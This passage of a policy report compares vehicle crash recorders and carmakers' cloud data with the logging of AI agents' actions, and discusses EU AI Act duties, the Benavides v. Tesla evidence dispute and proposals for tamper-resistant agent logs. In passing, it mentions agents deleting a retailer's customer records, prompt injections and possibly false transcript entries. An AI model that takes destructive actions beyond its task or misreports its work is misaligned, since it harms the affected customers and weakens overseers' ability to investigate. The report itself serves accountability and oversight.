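The timing is also less exact than the sampling rates suggest. Both sets of rules allow a reading labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any moment in the 1.1 seconds up to and including the impact. A car at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres in that time. An agent's transcript is better in one respect, because it normally includes the date and time of each entry.

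### Reading the recorder

A recorder is of little use if only the manufacturer can read it. *Data retrieval tools*, another section of the US code, requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale within 90 days of a vehicle's first sale. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) requires access through the car's standard diagnostic socket, or directly at the recorder if the crash has destroyed the socket. It also requires manufacturers to explain to approval authorities how to read and interpret the data, and to explain this to companies that make diagnostic tools if an authority asks.

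The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of the recorder's data to the car's owner or lessee. Mondaq's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns* lists five exceptions that let others retrieve the data: a court's authorisation, the owner's consent, a federal investigation, emergency medical care, and safety research that does not reveal the owner's identity. Data retrieved with a court's authorisation must still meet that court's standards for evidence, according to the U.S. Code (2015).

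The Driver Privacy Act covers only the recorder, not the much larger amount of data on the manufacturer's servers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers more. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, users of a connected car can demand the data their use generates, free of charge and in a machine-readable format. They can also have the manufacturer send it to someone else, such as an independent expert. The right covers raw and lightly processed data but not the manufacturer's analyses. The manufacturer can refuse only in narrow cases, such as to protect trade secrets.

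The Data Act might have helped the owners in the Münster study, most of whom received little information about their driving. It will rarely help an agent's user, because it covers connected products and the services tied to them, and a coding agent is usually neither. It also covers virtual assistants, but only when they interact with a connected product. The Act could therefore cover an assistant when it unlocks a car but would not cover it when it deletes a mailbox.

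German law also covers whether a person or a machine was in control, a question that often arises with agents. When certain cars switch between human and automated driving, they must store the time and their position. Taylor Wessing gives the retention period as six months, or three years if there was an accident. The car's owner must ensure that the other party to an accident gets the data if they need it for a claim. Under a similar rule for agents, the retailer would have had to record whether the agent or an employee was using the shared login, and to give that record to the customers whose data it lost.

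### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a crash-recorder rule for agents, but its logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and they do not apply yet. The Act also uses "provider" differently from this report, to mean the company that puts a finished AI system on the market, which may not be the company that runs the model. If a recruitment firm builds an agent on Claude that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers, the firm is the provider under the Act. This report calls such a company a "supplier."

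Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to automatically record, throughout its life, events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article has no equivalent of Part 563's list of readings, so a supplier could argue that a log complies even if it records a database call but not the query.

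Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the organisation that uses the system to each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. Providers commonly keep API logs for only 30 days.

Under Article 73, the supplier must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction resembles an order to leave a crashed car as it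 is. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

An authority can also demand the logs a supplier controls. An injured person has no such right under these articles, so the report may lead to a thorough investigation whose evidence the victim never sees.

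These duties were to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. AI in machinery will come under separate rules, but the Commission must include equivalents of Articles 19 and 73 in them, according to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

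The supplier's location makes little difference, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies outside the EU that put AI systems on the EU market. The agent's purpose matters much more. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but a coding agent, a personal assistant such as OpenClaw, or the retailer's database agent usually would not be, even if it caused serious damage.

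The duty to keep logs also leaves a gap when a high-risk agent uses another company's model. The recruitment firm must keep the logs it controls, but it does not control Anthropic's log of each API call. Unless the firm saves the prompts itself, the text the model received could disappear long before the six months end.

Other parts of the AI Act do apply to the companies that develop general-purpose models, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not postpone those parts. Developers of the most capable models must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. These reports could be useful, but the duty sets no minimum time for storing an ordinary user's session.

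| | Crash recorder | Carmaker's cloud data | High-risk agent, from 2027 or 2028 | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | Fixed list of readings | No general list | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | No general requirement |
| Storage | Locked after an airbag deploys, under the UN rules | Mostly the manufacturer's choice | At least six months | Provider's and operator's choice |
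| Format | Detailed specification | Machine-readable if an EU user requests the data | No detailed specification | Provider's and developers' choice |
| Who can read it | Anyone with the right tool and authority | Manufacturer, and EU users on request | Whoever holds the log, and authorities on request | Whoever holds the log |
| Main disclosure duty | Access with the owner's consent or a court's authorisation | To users under the Data Act and GDPR | To authorities | Personal data under the GDPR; otherwise mainly court orders |

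### Carmakers can withhold data too

A defender of AI providers could object that provider-held logs are more like a carmaker's cloud data than like a crash recorder. Carmakers also have considerable freedom to decide which cloud data to keep. A lawsuit against Tesla supports this objection.

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S in Florida hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver said he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up his phone. Electrek reports that within about three minutes the car had combined sensor video, crash-recorder data and other readings into one file and sent it to Tesla. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy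 for deletion, which was standard practice.

About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him but said the data was corrupted. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo then spent years trying to get the file from Tesla, which said it did not have it. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably deleted the copy on the company's central database. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony.

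In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. The plaintiffs' adviser, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence, because starting the computer can launch software updates. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. The data showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 35 metres away.

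In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. Tesla asked her to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It also argued that the file helped its case by showing that the driver had time to react.

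*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a carmaker's cloud data can be as hard to obtain as an AI provider's logs. But the plaintiffs could recover the evidence without Tesla's copy, because the police had kept the computer that had been steering the car. A user whose AI provider says it cannot find a log may have a transcript on their laptop, but the laptop does not contain the model that chose the actions or, usually, the exact input that model received.

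This difference may be disappearing. Greentheonly says Tesla has tightened access so much that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard that can contain data going back to the car's purchase. The format is proprietary, and Koopman calls extraction "super painful". An investigator who has the car but cannot decode its data is in a similar position to one who has a laptop containing an agent's encrypted reasoning.

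### Physical evidence

Even without the car's computer, investigators can learn something from the damage and the road. Mayer includes the laws of physics in the knowledge an investigator can use to test the data. For example, if a car skids to a stop on a level road, investigators can estimate its speed at the start of the skid as

v = √(2μgd)

where μ is the friction between the tyres and the road, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and d is the length of the skid. With friction of 0.7 and a skid of 20 metres, the speed was about 60 km/h. If the recorder shows 30 km/h at that point, then the recorder is wrong, the investigator has misjudged the friction, or the skid marks came from another car. Nobody has to trust the manufacturer to discover the conflict.

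Investigators have no similar formula for testing a transcript. A false entry about deleting 40 files can look exactly like a true one. Investigators can check whether the files are gone, but that does not show who deleted them. Even the retailer's database log, which another company held, was not enough on its own to establish that.

Some agents come much closer to a car than others.

| Deployment | What an investigator can seize | What can test the log |
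|---|---|---|
| Robot with its model on board | Model, sensor data and logs | Physical damage, camera footage |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own computer | Model and logs, including the exact input if saved | Changed files, outside services' records |
| Coding agent on a laptop | Transcript and changed files, but not the model | File backups, outside services' records, provider's log |
| Company's agent on a provider's API | Operator's logs and systems | Outside services' records, provider's log |
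| Agent on the provider's own hosting | Often little beyond account details | Outside services' records |

A robot that runs its own model is the closest match to a car, because an investigator could seize the machine that made the decision and measure what it hit. If the robot sends its camera images to a model on a provider's servers, the investigator could still measure what the robot hit, but seizing it would not secure the machine that made the decision.

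If an agent runs on an open-weight model on the operator's own computer, an investigator can preserve the model and run it again on the same input. The investigator can't do this with a provider's model that has since changed. But the operator may be able to edit every log on that computer, whereas EU rules require car manufacturers to protect a crash recorder's data from manipulation. Seizing the whole system is therefore most useful if the operator has also been sending copies of the logs to a place where the operator can't change them.

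### Recording more before an incident

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System-related causes include dangerous material in the training data, contextual causes include prompt injections, and cognitive causes include misunderstanding a request. They say activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools could show which causes mattered. In the retailer's case, deleting the records of people who shared an address looks like a cognitive error, but an investigator needs to see the model's input to rule out a misleading instruction from another source.

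The proposal is useful because developers could agree on which records to keep before they know what will go wrong. But it has no legal force, and a company that fears lawsuits may prefer to keep fewer. A duty like those in Articles 19 and 73 of the AI Act would be more reliable if it also covered agents with access to payments, email or important databases, whatever field they are used in.

Logging standards could settle the format. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, has conventions that give common names to details such as the model, the conversation and each tool call, which makes it easier to join logs from different companies' software. But in the 2025 versions, recording the text of prompts and replies and the arguments and results of tool calls was optional and was supposed to be off by default. An operator could therefore follow the conventions and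 still lack the most important evidence. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have also been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging in AI systems. It could supply some of the detail missing from Article 12, but a law or contract would still have to require companies to use it.

Operators can create their own records by sending every request to the model through a gateway, a server they control that saves the full request and the reply. They can also log each tool call where it runs and give the agent its own login. The gateway can't capture text that the provider adds later or reasoning that the provider hides, but it saves what the harness sent, which many agents do not.

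The volume is manageable if the gateway avoids saving the same text repeatedly. Suppose each step of a session adds a tokens and each request repeats the whole conversation. After n steps, saving every request in full takes

a · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 new tokens per step and 200 steps, that comes to 20.1 million tokens, or roughly 80 MB of English text. Saving only the new text takes 200,000 tokens, or less than 1 MB. The gateway should also save a hash of each full request, so that an investigator can confirm that the reconstructed version is exact.

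Privacy is a more serious problem than storage. Crash recorders protect drivers' privacy by saving very little, and the EU's rules forbid manufacturers from supplying the data along with anything that identifies a person. An agent's log has to save more, because the emails and documents the agent read may be the evidence. A complete log could contain customers' medical details, employees' private messages and working passwords, which would make it a target for attackers. Operators should remove passwords before saving the log, encrypt the rest, and record each time somebody opens it.

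For some documents, a hash may be enough. If the agent read a confidential contract, the operator could save the contract's hash instead of its text, and an investigator with a copy could later check whether it was the version the agent read. A hash doesn't protect a phone number or another short value, because somebody could hash every possible value until one matched. It is also useless if nobody keeps a copy of the document.

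An agent log that overwrote itself, as a car's crash recorder does, would better protect privacy, but it would often lose the record of a mistake before anyone looked for it. A crash triggers the recorder at once, whereas nobody may notice an agent's mistake for months. A log overwritten after 30 days would have been gone before Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, unless something had locked it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full record for at least six months when an agent deletes data, spends money or sends something to an outsider, and to delete other sessions sooner.

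Hidden reasoning needs a different remedy, because operators can't record what they never receive in readable form. One could be based on the US rule on crash recorders, which requires manufacturers to make sure that others can read the recorder, but not to publish how the car works. A similar law could require AI providers to decrypt the reasoning stored on a customer's disk when a court orders it. An independent expert could read it under a confidentiality order, which would largely address the providers' concern that competitors might copy their models. The law would also have to set how long providers must keep their old decryption keys.
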